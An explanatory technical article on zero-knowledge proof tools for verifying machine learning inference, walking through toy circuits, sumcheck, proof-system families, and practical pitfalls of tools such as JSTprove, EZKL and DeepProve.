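# Usable Cryptographic Proof Tools for Verifying Machine Learning Inference

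## The problem of unverifiable model outputs and how a proof addresses it

A proof of inference is a file that someone can check to confirm that a stated output came from running a stated machine learning model on a stated input. Inference means using a trained model to compute an answer. The checker does not run the model again, and in many designs never sees its weights, the numbers that training produced. Research on such proofs is called zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML, after the branch of cryptography that supplies the methods. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) dates the first system to 2017. For years afterwards, a cryptographer had to adapt the proof to each model, but several software tools now do this automatically from an ordinary model file.

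### What a customer cannot check

A customer of a hosted language model receives only text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a proof system for large language models, lists what the customer can't tell from that text: which model produced it, whether the provider rounded the weights more coarsely than advertised, whether the provider cut the answer short, and whether the random choices in it used the promised randomness. The provider has a motive to save money by running a smaller model or by quantizing the same one, which means replacing its real-valued numbers with whole numbers at a chosen scale. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds the more innocent possibility that a provider under heavy load may reroute requests to a less busy variant. The customer would be equally unable to tell if an intruder had tampered with the model.

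There is some evidence that unofficial resellers substitute models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they send requests. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers and audited three. Of the 24 endpoints they tested, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares replies to crafted queries with each model's known response patterns. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The audit looked for substitution only at these three resellers, not at official providers. Fingerprinting is also probabilistic, so a failed check is evidence of substitution but not proof.

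A customer can try to test a service by comparing its replies with those expected from the advertised model. Cai and colleagues define P_spec(y|x) as the probability that the advertised model gives reply y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) as the same probability for whatever is actually running. An auditor wants to test whether the two agree for all the prompts that matter. Telling model families apart by their text is fairly easy, with about 98% accuracy in earlier work. But when Cai and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to separate four models from their own 8-bit versions, it scored between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. A provider can also send only some of the traffic to the cheaper model, or recognize well-known benchmark questions and send those to the advertised one. Later tests do better. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a drop from 16-bit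 to 4-bit weights produces a detectable difference on the right probe, though which probe works depends on the model. Even a good test of this kind judges a service over many queries, so it cannot establish whether the advertised model produced a particular answer.

### A model small enough to prove by hand

A proof attaches the evidence to the single answer. The party that runs the model and makes the proof is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. Their dealings are easiest to follow on a model with one input and two weights:

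y = 3x + 2

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime, meaning that they keep only the remainder after division by that prime. Take the prime 13. For the input x = 5 the model gives 17, which leaves the remainder 4, so the prover reports y = 4. (Real systems use far larger primes, partly so that results do not wrap around like this by accident.)

The prover and verifier first agree on a circuit, which is the model rewritten as a fixed set of equations. Call the weights w and b, and the intermediate product t. The circuit then has two constraints:

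w · x − t = 0 (mod 13)

t + b − y = 0 (mod 13)

The witness is the full list of values that satisfies the constraints for this run: w = 3, b = 2, x = 5, t = 2, y = 4. Here t is 2 because 3 · 5 = 15, which reduces to 2 modulo 13. The verifier sees x and y, while w, b and t may stay private.

If the weights are hidden, these two constraints alone cannot verify the output, because the prover can find weights that fit any answer. To report y = 7, for example, the prover can set b = 5, and both equations still hold. To prevent this, the prover publishes a commitment beforehand, which is a short fingerprint of the weights, and further constraints require w and b to match it. Now only y = 4 passes for x = 5. A plain hash of the weights would work as the fingerprint if the weights did not need to stay secret. It would not hide them here, because this toy example has only 169 possible pairs of weights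 and anyone could hash them all. Commitments that must hide their contents therefore mix in a secret random number.

A common format for such equations packs them into three matrices. In the notation of Lavin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, with z standing for the witness written as a column of numbers headed by a 1, the circuit becomes

(A z) ∘ (B z) = C z

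where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. For the toy model the first row of A picks out w, the first row of B picks out x, and the first row of C picks out t. A neural network gives the same kind of object with vastly more rows, after a step that scales its decimal weights to whole numbers. Functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, usually become lookups instead: the constraint requires that an input and its output appear together in a fixed table.

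### Checking and hiding are separate properties

The crudest proof for the toy model is the witness itself. The verifier puts the five numbers into the equations, compares the weights with the commitment, and accepts or rejects. That works perfectly well, but it reveals everything and is as long as the computation. Cryptographers ask for up to three properties, and the crude proof has the first two:

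- Completeness: the verifier accepts an honest prover's proof of a true statement.
- Soundness: the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, meaning a chance too small to matter in practice.
- Zero-knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the private values beyond the truth of the statement.

Lavin and colleagues add a refinement called knowledge soundness, which requires that a prover who convinces the verifier must have a valid witness. They also note that soundness in the short proofs in common use is computational, meaning that it holds against any prover with realistic computing power, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard.

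Many proof systems let a client check a computation without hiding the data behind it. SafetyNets (2017) was not zero-knowledge and didn't need to be, because the client supplied both the model and the input. Sable isn't zero-knowledge either. Each of its proofs reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Even systems labelled "zk" may not use zero-knowledge. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that "zk" rollups, services that compress batches of blockchain transactions into one proof, typically work on public transactions and never use the zero-knowledge part. A company with secret weights does need zero-knowledge, because a short proof without it may leak them.

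### How a random challenge replaces a long check

So far the verifier has had to look at every equation. It can instead ask one unpredictable question that a false claim will almost certainly fail. The sumcheck protocol, which many zkML systems use, does this for long sums. Each entry of a matrix product is such a sum, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) observe in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, and neural networks consist largely of matrix products.

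Suppose the prover runs the toy model on the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and claims that the outputs sum to 12 modulo 13. The claim is true, because the outputs are 5, 8, 11 and 14, which sum to 38. We label each input x with two bits a and b, so that x = 1 + a + 2b, where b no longer denotes the weight. The output is then f(a, b) = 5 + 3a + 6b, and the protocol runs as follows.

1. The prover adds up over b only, leaves a as an unknown X, and sends the result, the line 3 + 6X. The verifier checks that its values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claim: 3 + 9 = 12.
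2. The verifier picks a random challenge, say 4. The line has the value 27 there, which is 1 modulo 13. The prover now has to defend that value.
3. The prover fixes a = 4 and sends the line for b, which is 4 + 6Y. The verifier checks that 4 + 10 = 14, which is 1.
4. The verifier picks a second challenge, say 7. The second line gives 46, which is 7. The verifier works out f(4, 7) = 59, which is also 7, and accepts.

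Now suppose the prover falsely claims a sum of 10. The true first line would fail the first check, so the prover must send a different one, such as 1 + 8X. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 1. Unless the challenge is 1, the prover is then committed to another false value and faces the same difficulty in the next round. Over both rounds, the chance that the verifier accepts the false claim is at most 2 in 13.

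That is a poor guarantee, but it improves quickly with the size of the number system. The number of rounds grows slowly, since a sum of 2^n terms takes n rounds and about a million terms take twenty. Sable draws these challenges from roughly 2^124 values, so over twenty rounds of straight lines a cheating prover would have a chance below 2^−119 of succeeding. The prover still has to pass over all the data, which is why making a proof takes a lot of computation and checking it takes comparatively little. At the end of the toy run, the verifier could compute f(4, 7) because the formula was public and short. When the weights are private, the prover instead opens the commitment at the random point by revealing one value (or a masked version of it) and proving that it agrees with the published fingerprint.

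This exchange needs a verifier who is present and picks challenges honestly, and a third party who reads the record later can't tell whether the challenges were random. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the live verifier. The prover computes each challenge by hashing everything sent so far, and anyone can recompute the hashes afterwards. The check is sound only if the prover has to choose the line before learning the challenge. A prover who knew in advance that the first challenge would be 1 could send the false line 1 + 8X and pass. Under the transform, changing the line changes the challenge. A cheat can still try false lines offline until one passes, which would take a dozen or so attempts in the toy example but is infeasible when the set of challenges is large enough.

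The hash has to cover the whole public statement and every earlier message from the prover. *VRMaaS* (2026), which describes a proof service for the reward models used in training, warns that a malicious prover can choose any omitted item after seeing the challenge. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) cites a construction by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov that, for any hash function, yields a circuit on which a widely used kind of sumcheck proof accepts a false statement. That circuit depends on the hash, and an ordinary neural network does not, so the practical danger to zkML is probably small. Still, security after the transform rests partly on an assumption about how real hash functions behave.

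### Three families of proof system

Most tools have a front end, a compiler that turns the model into a circuit, and a back end, a proof system that proves that the prover's values satisfy the circuit. In *SoK*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that the back end usually combines a protocol that reduces the circuit to claims about polynomials with a scheme for committing to those polynomials and opening them at chosen points. Zero-knowledge tools draw on three families.

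PLONK-style systems lay the computation out as a table and require every row to satisfy a fixed equation. With public weights, the toy model fits in one row that holds x and y and satisfies 3x − y + 2 = 0. Further constraints force cells that should hold the same value to agree. The prover turns the columns into polynomials, so that all the row equations become one polynomial identity, which the verifier tests at a random point. *PLONK* (Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru, 2019) introduced the design. Halo2, a widely used software library in the same style, adds custom row equations and lookup tables, and the tool EZKL builds on it. *Jolt Atlas* (2026), which presents a competing system, objects that Halo2 does not exploit the regular structure of matrix products, so the prover does nearly the full work for every multiplication.

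Layer-by-layer sumcheck systems follow the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The prover starts with a claim about the network's output. A sumcheck reduces it to a claim about the previous layer, evaluated at a random point, and this repeats until only claims about the input and the committed weights remain. The protocol suits neural networks because they are also organized in layers, and Xia and colleagues place most provers for large language models in this family. JSTprove also uses GKR. The protocol does not specify how to commit to the weights, so a designer has to add a separate commitment scheme.

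Hash-based systems avoid elliptic curves, the algebraic structures behind most PLONK-style commitments. The prover encodes the data with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy and ensures that encodings of different data differ in many places. It then builds a tree of hashes over the encoded data and uses the root as the commitment. The verifier requests the values at randomly chosen positions and the hashes that link each value to the root, all of which go into the proof. There is some dispute about how many positions are enough. Skatharoudis (2026) reports in *SoK* that nearly all deployed systems set their parameters using conjectures whose strongest forms mathematicians disproved in late 2025. The proven bounds still hold, and Skatharoudis calls the practical correction modest.

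The families differ most in their setup, the step that produces the public parameters. In some schemes the setup uses a secret random number, and anyone who keeps a copy may be able to forge proofs. To reduce this risk, groups run the setup as a joint ceremony, which is safe as long as at least one participant destroys their share. One such ceremony serves every PLONK circuit up to a size limit (Sefranek, 2023, *How to Simulate PLONK*). Groth16, an older system with very small proofs, needs a new setup whenever the circuit changes, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (2025).

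| Family | Setup | Examples of proof size | What security rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK-style | One trusted ceremony for all circuits up to a size limit; none with some commitment schemes | About 0.5 KB for PLONK itself (Sefranek); 28 KB for the language model GPT-2 in Halo2 (Peng and colleagues) | Usually hard problems on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could solve |
| Layer-by-layer sumcheck (GKR) | Depends on the commitment scheme | 341 KB for a 15-million-parameter image network (Peng and colleagues); under 200 kB for a 13-billion-parameter language model (Xia and colleagues) | The assumptions of the commitment scheme |
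| Hash-based | No trusted ceremony | 10 KB to 1 MB in general use (*Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks*); 106 to 477 MiB for language models in Sable (Solberg) | A collision-resistant hash function; plausibly safe against quantum computers |

The rows overlap more than the table suggests. Sable, for instance, runs sumchecks over a hash-based commitment, which removes the need for a trusted ceremony but also accounts for much of Sable's size. Xia and colleagues treat the interactive protocol and the commitment scheme as largely independent choices. Someone choosing a tool can therefore often learn more from the name of the commitment scheme than from the name of the family.

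### Why this was specialist work

In the early systems, researchers designed the circuits by hand and made them efficient with tricks that were easy to get wrong. vCNN (2020), a system for image networks, replaced the many multiplications in a convolution with a single product of two sums. On its own, this shortcut accepts wrong outputs if their total is right, so vCNN adds an extra variable to keep the individual outputs separate. Peng and colleagues count ZEN (2021) among the first compilers for turning models into circuits. It took a trained model from PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, quantized it, generated the constraints and proved them with Groth16. The proofs were 192 bytes long, but each took from 147 to 4,710 seconds to make on small networks, and changing the circuit required another setup. Other projects, such as circomlib-ml, supplied ready-made circuit pieces that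 an engineer still had to assemble in a special-purpose language. Gold, Freiberg and colleagues (2025), in *JSTprove*, identify the remaining barrier as the need for skills in both machine learning and advanced cryptography, a combination few engineers have.

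## From a model file to a checked proof: what the tools automate

JSTprove, which the company Inference Labs introduced in October 2025, automates this work with four commands: compile, witness, prove and verify. The engineer supplies a trained model and an input. JSTprove then uses Polyhedra Network's Expander Compiler Collection (ECC) to build the circuit and Expander, a prover based on GKR, to generate the proof. Running the commands requires no knowledge of cryptography, but the engineer still has to make several choices, some of which determine whether the finished proof is meaningful.

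### JSTprove's four commands

The engineer supplies the model as an ONNX file. ONNX is an open format that stores a trained model as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix product, and each edge is an array of numbers passed from one operation to the next. PyTorch and TensorFlow, a similar library, can both export to ONNX, so the engineer trains the model in the usual way.

JSTprove's compile command takes the ONNX file and writes a circuit file and a quantized copy of the model. Gold and colleagues divide the work into three stages. The tool first reads the graph and extracts the layers and weights. It then multiplies every weight by a fixed power of two and rounds the result down to a whole number. Finally, it translates each layer into constraints, which ECC assembles into a circuit.

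Writing those constraints used to require a cryptographer, and many of them correspond to nothing in the original model. For example, ReLU is a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, but numbers modulo a prime have no sign (modulo 13, −1 and 12 are the same number). The circuit therefore needs a range check, a constraint that a value lies within a stated interval, to establish which values count as negative. JSTprove also adds range checks to every multiplication to check that the prover rounded the product correctly.

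The witness command takes the circuit and a JSON file with the input, and writes the model's output and the witness. This step uses no cryptography. JSTprove scales the input, runs the quantized model and records the intermediate values. It also computes helper values that are easy to check with equations but awkward to compute with them. To range-check a number, for example, JSTprove finds its binary digits with ordinary code, and the constraints then check that each digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits represent the number.

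The prove command generates the entire proof from the circuit and the witness. Expander commits to the values, runs the sumchecks and derives the random challenges by hashing. Gold and colleagues give an example that includes only file paths and no cryptographic options.

The verify command checks the proof. The paper's pipeline diagram shows it taking only the circuit and the proof, but the example command also takes the input, the output and the witness file. An engineer who runs all four commands on one laptop won't notice the difference. Someone trying to convince an outsider would have to send the proof and the witness, which contains the private values. Anyone with a secret model should check exactly what that file contains before sending it.

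In version 2.12.0, current in April 2026, Gold and colleagues give the commands longer names and a different file format than in the paper, but the order is the same and verification still takes the witness file. This version also has a second back end, Remainder. Its developers describe the project as experimental and strongly discourage production use.

### EZKL's longer sequence

EZKL, from the company Zkonduit, does the same job in more steps. According to its *Setup* page, a developer prepares the circuit and keys, a user makes proofs, and a verifier checks them.

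| Step | JSTprove (paper) | JSTprove 2.12.0 | EZKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose settings | – | – | `gen-settings`, then optionally `calibrate-settings` |
| Fetch public parameters | – | – | `get-srs` |
| Build the circuit | `compile` | `msgpack_compile` | `compile-circuit` |
| Make keys | – | – | `setup` |
| Run the model | `witness` | `run_gen_witness` | `gen-witness` |
| Make the proof | `prove` | `run_prove_witness` | `prove` |
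| Check the proof | `verify` | `run_gen_verify` | `verify` |

The `gen-settings` command reads the ONNX file and writes a settings file with default values for the numeric scales, the size of the circuit and the privacy of each part. Calibration then runs the model on sample data and adjusts these settings for either accuracy or low resource use. The engineer does not encounter these settings in JSTprove's documented examples.

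EZKL's back end uses Halo2 with KZG, a commitment scheme built on elliptic curves that needs public parameters from a trusted setup. The `get-srs` command downloads these parameters as a file called a structured reference string. The `setup` command then uses this file and the compiled circuit to produce a proving key for the prover and a much less revealing verification key for the verifier.

The last steps resemble JSTprove's. EZKL's *Prove* page describes the witness as a record of the input, every layer's output and the final answer, and says the prover combines it with the proving key to make the proof. Checking is different because EZKL's `verify` takes the proof, the settings, the verification key and the reference string, but not the witness, so the prover does not have to share the witness. EZKL can also write the verifier as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain,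 so other programs on that blockchain can act on a checked output.

The documentation is out of date in places. EZKL's *Getting Started* page calls `compile_model`, but the Python reference lists only `compile_circuit`, so an engineer who copies the code from that page will probably get an error.

The settings file also determines who sees what. EZKL's *Visibility* page lets the developer set the input, the weights and the output separately, and the choice takes effect at setup. The main options are:

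- Private: only the prover knows the value, and the prover can choose it freely.
- Public: the value goes into the proof file.
- Fixed: setup builds the value into the circuit. Anyone with the proving key can read it, but the verification key contains only a commitment.
- Hashed: the proof file contains a hash of the value, which the verifier can compare with a hash published earlier.

Another option puts a KZG commitment in the proof file instead of a hash. The option is called `kzgcommit` on the *Visibility* page and `polycommit` in the newer Python reference.

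### How the other front ends differ

EZKL turns the whole model into one circuit for a general-purpose proof system. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) presents a compiler that takes the same approach but starts from TensorFlow models. It optimizes the Halo2 circuits it produces and has handled image networks and a reduced version of GPT-2. According to Gold and colleagues, the compiler has trouble with the full variety of model designs and with the resources needed to compile very large models.

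*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), a later paper that shares two authors with ZKML, moves away from the single circuit. It estimates that a general-purpose system could need hundreds of hours to prove one inference of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. ZKTorch translates 61 kinds of layer into 20 "basic blocks", each with its own small proof protocol. This produces many small proofs, which ZKTorch folds together. It adds two proofs of the same kind using a random multiplier, which gives one combined claim that will almost certainly fail if either original was false. Earlier folding of this type had to add proofs one at a time, but ZKTorch can combine them in pairs on many processors at once.

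DeepProve, from the company Lagrange Labs, uses sumchecks for the matrix products and lookups for most of the rest. Its main innovation is to let a language model finish generating text and then prove that the whole output sequence is correct (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026, *DeepProve*). The model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time and feeds each one back in as input. A circuit that imitated this loop would grow with the square of the text's length or have to simulate computer memory. In October 2025 Gold and colleagues listed only simple fully connected networks and image networks as supported. By June 2026 Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve* repository listed GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as working end to end. Lagrange Labs also advertises support for safetensors and GGUF, the file formats in which developers usually publish language models. *Jolt Atlas* criticizes the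 open-source version for lacking the lookups needed to prove that an operation read the right entries of an array.

zkPyTorch comes from Polyhedra and shares the Expander back end with JSTprove, but it accepts a wider range of models, including transformers, the design behind most language models. It converts a PyTorch model to ONNX, adds helper operations, quantizes the result and then simplifies the circuit at several levels. Polyhedra's *zkPyTorch* page promises that unmodified models will work. Its list of questions and answers is more cautious, and warns that some custom or dynamic layers may need adapting.

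Jolt Atlas relies mainly on lookup tables. A full table for an operation on two 64-bit numbers would need 2^128 entries, so Jolt Atlas splits the inputs into short chunks and uses a small table for each. It also shrinks the tables for functions such as tanh, which flatten out at large inputs, by dividing the input by 4 without correcting for it afterwards, which changes the model. *Jolt Atlas* reports output differences of up to about 0.43 (55 units on a scale where 128 stands for 1) and calls this acceptable for most tasks. That seems optimistic for a function whose outputs all lie between −1 and 1, and an engineer should measure the altered model's accuracy before relying on it.

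zkComposer is not a front end in the same sense, since it doesn't read model files. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, start from the circuits of two earlier research systems, zkCNN and zkGPT, and split the proof into parts that cover successive groups of layers. The prover commits once to the values at each boundary and uses the same commitment in the proofs on both sides, which forces the output of one part to equal the input of the next. The parts can then run on separate processors, or one after another on a machine with less memory. A model-file compiler could adopt the same method.

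| Tool | Input | Layers or models | Back end | Setup | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSTprove | ONNX | 17 operators, mainly for image networks | Expander or Remainder | No setup command | Advertised; the paper describes no masking |
| EZKL | ONNX | Neural networks, including transformers, and decision trees | Halo2 | Downloaded parameters, then keys for each circuit | Implemented, for the values set to private |
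| ZKML | TensorFlow | Image networks, reduced GPT-2 | Halo2 | Depends on the commitment scheme | Supplied by Halo2 |
| DeepProve | ONNX, safetensors, GGUF | Image networks, GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 | Sumcheck and lookups | Trusted parameters | Advertised, but doubtful in the released code |
| ZKTorch | ONNX | 61 kinds of layer | Its own protocols over KZG, with folding | Trusted parameters, which the user may have to generate | Defined in the paper; the README has no masking option |
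| zkPyTorch | PyTorch, through ONNX | Image networks, transformers | Expander | None needed, according to Polyhedra | Advertised, without a description of the method |
| Jolt Atlas | ONNX | 19 operators, including softmax | Lookups and sumcheck | Trusted parameters | A stage of the prover described in the paper |
| zkComposer | Circuits from zkCNN and zkGPT | Three image networks, GPT-2 | GKR | As in the system it extends | Masking, with a security proof |

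The last column matters most to a company with secret weights. Halo2 already hides private values, but a tool based on sumchecks has to add this protection. Sanjaya and colleagues identify two leaks in plain GKR. Each message in a sumcheck reveals a combination of the layer's values, and each layer's sumcheck ends by revealing the layer at two random points. To prevent both, the prover adds random polynomials that cancel out in the checks but disguise everything the verifier sees. Jolt Atlas sends commitments instead of the messages, blends the real run with a random one, and proves that the hidden messages would have passed the checks.

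Lagrange Labs calls DeepProve a zero-knowledge proof system, but it is the most doubtful case. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a prototype that reuses DeepProve's prover and verifier and adds no masking. The paper doesn't claim that the prototype is zero-knowledge, because the prototype's proofs may reveal information about the weights. This suggests that the reused DeepProve code does no masking. A company that wants to hide its weights should ask Lagrange Labs which release, if any, includes masking.

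### What the engineer still has to decide

According to EZKL, developers need no expertise in cryptography, proof theory or circuit design. That is a fair description of the commands, but the remaining decisions mostly look like ordinary engineering settings, so developers can easily get them wrong without noticing.

The numeric scale is the factor that multiplies a model's values before they are converted to integers. At a scale of 2^7, or 128, a weight of 0.004 becomes 0.512, which rounds down to 0. At a scale of 2^16 it becomes 262, which is accurate to about one part in two thousand. But larger scales produce larger products, so the circuit has to allow a wider range of values. If a correctly computed value falls outside the interval that a range check allows, the prover can't prove a correct answer. If a value wraps around the prime modulus and no constraint catches it, the circuit may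 accept a wrong answer. Gold and colleagues therefore warn developers to choose the scale and the permitted range together.

EZKL's calibration helps, but it depends on the sample data. If real inputs are more extreme than the samples, a value can fall outside the lookup table and the proof will fail. EZKL has a safety margin for this, and larger margins are safer but slower, according to its reference. EZKL also warns that even with a sensible scale, the outputs may differ slightly from the original model's. Lagrange Labs reports that with 12-bit numbers, GPT-2's outputs in DeepProve have a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% to the originals. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.) A difference that small can still change which answer comes first when two are nearly tied.

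Unsupported operators are a more visible problem. ONNX defines more than 180 operators, and Jolt Atlas handles 19 of them. JSTprove supports 17, but not softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and is a standard part of the attention layers in language models. If the tool reports an error during compilation, the engineer can replace the operator with a supported one and retrain, but the proof will be about the new model, and accuracy tests of the old one no longer apply. Sometimes the engineer can just leave the operator out. A softmax at the end of an image classifier doesn't change which class has the highest score, so the verifier can apply it after checking the proof.

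The circuit also fixes the shape of the input. In EZKL's example, the developer exports the model with a dummy input, a random array the size of one 224 × 224 color image, and the resulting circuit accepts only inputs of that size. If the shape is too small for longer texts or larger images, the developer has to compile a new circuit and distribute new keys. A shape that is too large adds work to every proof, because inputs have to be padded to fill it. In JSTprove's tests, tripling the width and height of the image raised ECC's estimate of the computation the circuit requires about eightfold.

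If the path to the input file is blank or wrong, ZKTorch generates a random input and continues, according to the instructions in UIUC Kang Lab's *ZKTorch* repository. A typo in the path can therefore produce a valid proof about random data instead of the intended input.

Privacy settings can hide too much as well as too little. By default, EZKL keeps the input and weights private and makes the output public. Its documentation gives the example of a model that computes z = cx + y, where c is the weight. Under the defaults, the prover shows only that they know some x, y and c that give z. They can do this for any z by setting c and x to 0 and y to z, so the verifier learns nothing about the advertised model from a valid proof. Accepting every default can therefore recreate the problem of the toy model without a commitment.

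Fixing or hashing the weights solves this problem. Proving takes less computation with fixed weights, but a company can't give the proving key to anyone who shouldn't see the weights, and each new version of the model needs a new verifier. With hashed weights, the verifier stays the same and only the expected hash changes. A hash can also tie the input to its source. If a camera signs the hash of a photo, the verifier can check the signature and the proof separately and confirm that both refer to the same photo. As with the toy model's weights, neither fixing nor hashing hides a value that has only a few possibilities.

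Tools that need trusted parameters leave open where those parameters come from. EZKL has a command that generates them locally, but it is marked for testing only. The parameters supplied with ZKTorch are too small for most models, and its instructions are to create a larger file with a separate tool. A prover who does only that is the sole participant in the ceremony, and could keep the secret number and forge proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* uses parameters from DeepProve's test routine in its experiments, which is adequate for measuring speed but not for convincing anyone else that a proof is valid. A verifier should insist on parameters from a public ceremony.

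Memory often limits these tools before time does. On a laptop with 36 GB, JSTprove could compile a small image network for inputs 84 pixels wide, using almost 28 GB, but at 112 pixels compilation ran out of memory. Proving the 84-pixel version took only about half as much memory as compiling it, so a machine with enough memory to prove a model may not have enough to compile it. Language models need far more memory. Sanjaya and colleagues measured a peak of 240.5 GB for zkGPT on 64 tokens and 532.4 GB on 256. By making zkComposer's partial proofs one after another, they reduced the peak for GPT-2 by a factor of up to 8.1.

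An engineer who runs out of memory has to reduce something, most obviously the numeric scale or the input size. In EZKL, for example, raising `logrows` by one doubles the number of rows in the circuit, and calibrating for low resource use favors other settings that make the table smaller. The engineer then needs to test the quantized model's accuracy again, because the proof will be about that model.

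## How a model's arithmetic is turned into checkable equations

A trained model multiplies decimal numbers such as 1.37 and 0.62, but a circuit can only add and multiply whole numbers modulo a prime. JSTprove bridges the difference with fixed-point arithmetic, which treats every number as a whole multiple of a small unit. Gold and colleagues pick a scale α, always a power of two, and replace each real number z with

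ẑ = ⌊αz⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The unit is therefore 1/α.

### Rescaling a product

Multiplying two of these whole numbers, a and b, also multiplies their scales, so the product has the scale α². To get back to α, the tool has to divide by α and drop the remainder. Circuits have no operation for division with rounding, so the prover works out the quotient q and the remainder r separately, and the circuit checks that

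ab = αq + r, with 0 ≤ r < α

The quotient q is the rescaled product. The table follows 1.37 × 0.62, whose true value is 0.8494, at two scales.

| Step | α = 16 | α = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.37 becomes | 21 | 350 |
| 0.62 becomes | 9 | 158 |
| Product | 189 | 55,300 |
| Quotient and remainder | 16 · 11 + 13 | 256 · 216 + 4 |
| Result | 11/16 = 0.6875 | 216/256 = 0.84375 |
| Error | 19% | 0.7% |

Most of the error at α = 16 comes from rounding the two factors, since 21/16 × 9/16 is already only about 0.74. Rounding the scaled factors to the nearest whole number would give 22 and 10, for a final result of 0.8125.

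A tool that never rescaled would multiply the scale by α at every layer. With α = 2^16, the scale would reach 2^256 after fifteen layers, which is too large even for the 254-bit primes that many elliptic-curve systems use. *Bionetta* (2025), a paper on another zkML system, notes that the earlier converter keras2circom left this overflow problem unsolved.

### Why the remainder needs a range check

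The equation alone does not determine q. At α = 16, the circuit has to check that 189 = 16q + r. The correct values q = 11 and r = 13 satisfy this, but so do q = 0 and r = 189. A prover who uses the second pair can report that 1.37 × 0.62 is 0. Any q works if the prover sets r to 189 − 16q. Only the condition 0 ≤ r < 16 rules out the wrong values.

A circuit without that condition is under-constrained, meaning it accepts values that no honest run would produce. Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem, because honest runs give q = 11 and their proofs pass. The verifier can't detect it from the proof either. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* that attackers have forged transactions by exploiting under-constrained circuits in deployed zero-knowledge systems.

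Circuits cannot compare two numbers directly, so JSTprove checks the range of r through its binary digits. For α = 16 the prover supplies four digits, and the circuit checks that

dᵢ(dᵢ − 1) = 0 for each digit

d₀ + 2d₁ + 4d₂ + 8d₃ = r

The first equation forces each digit to be 0 or 1. The correct remainder, 13, has the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, starting from the ones place. Four binary digits can represent at most 15, so a prover cannot pass off 189 as the remainder.

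Splitting a number into binary digits takes one constraint per digit, plus one to add them up. EZKL uses larger digits, in base 16,384 by default, and looks each one up in a table of allowed values. A 28-bit number then needs two lookups instead of a constraint for each of its 28 binary digits.

### Signs and wraparound

These equations hold only modulo the prime, which gives a prover another way to cheat. With the prime 9967, which *Bionetta* uses for a small example of its own, the values q = 8,110 and r = 0 pass the range check on r. They also satisfy the equation, because 16 · 8,110 = 129,760, which leaves a remainder of 189 when divided by 9967. The prover could then report that 1.37 × 0.62 is about 507.

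JSTprove therefore range-checks the quotient too. If q must lie between 0 and 511, then 16q + r is at most 8191. That is less than 9967, so the equation must hold in ordinary whole-number arithmetic, and q = 11 is the only solution.

Negative products need one more step. By convention, the upper half of the numbers modulo the prime stands for negative numbers, so −198 becomes 9,769. Dividing 9,769 by 16 would give the wrong quotient. JSTprove avoids this by adding a constant that makes every valid product nonnegative. If all products lie between −α · 2^(ν−1) and α · 2^(ν−1) − 1, the circuit checks that

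ab + α · 2^(ν−1) = αq′ + r, with 0 ≤ r < α and 0 ≤ q′ < 2^ν

and then subtracts 2^(ν−1) from q′ to get the real quotient.

For −1.37 × 0.62 at α = 16, the scaled factors round down to −22 and 9, whose product is −198. With ν = 9, adding the constant 4,096 gives 3,898 = 16 · 243 + 10. Subtracting 256 from the quotient 243 leaves −13, which represents −13/16 = −0.8125. The same multiplication without the minus sign gave 0.6875, because rounding down moves positive numbers toward zero and negative numbers away from it.

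The method works only if the products stay within the assumed limits. For example, 6.25 × 6.25 is about 39. At α = 16, both factors become 100 and their product is 10,000, which is 33 modulo 9967. The circuit rescales this using 33 = 16 · 2 + 1, and the quotient 2 represents 2/16 = 0.125. Every range check passes, so an honest prover can produce a valid proof of this wrong result.

Primes used in practice leave more room for large values than 9967 does, though sometimes not much more. Many fast proof systems use primes of about 31 bits. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, warn that the product of two numbers wider than 16 bits can exceed such a prime. The tool then has to split each number into several pieces, which makes the circuit much larger.

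### Maximum and ReLU

Range checks also make comparisons possible. To prove that x is the larger of a and b, JSTprove uses three constraints:

x − a ≥ 0

x − b ≥ 0

(x − a)(x − b) = 0

To prove that x is the larger of a and b, the prover shows that x ≥ a, x ≥ b and (x − a)(x − b) = 0. The first two constraints are range checks, and the third forces x to equal a or b. ReLU is the special case in which b is 0. If the input is −13, the third constraint allows only −13 and 0, and x ≥ 0 rules out −13. Without the third constraint, the prover could report an output of 100. Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each patch of an image, use the same pattern.

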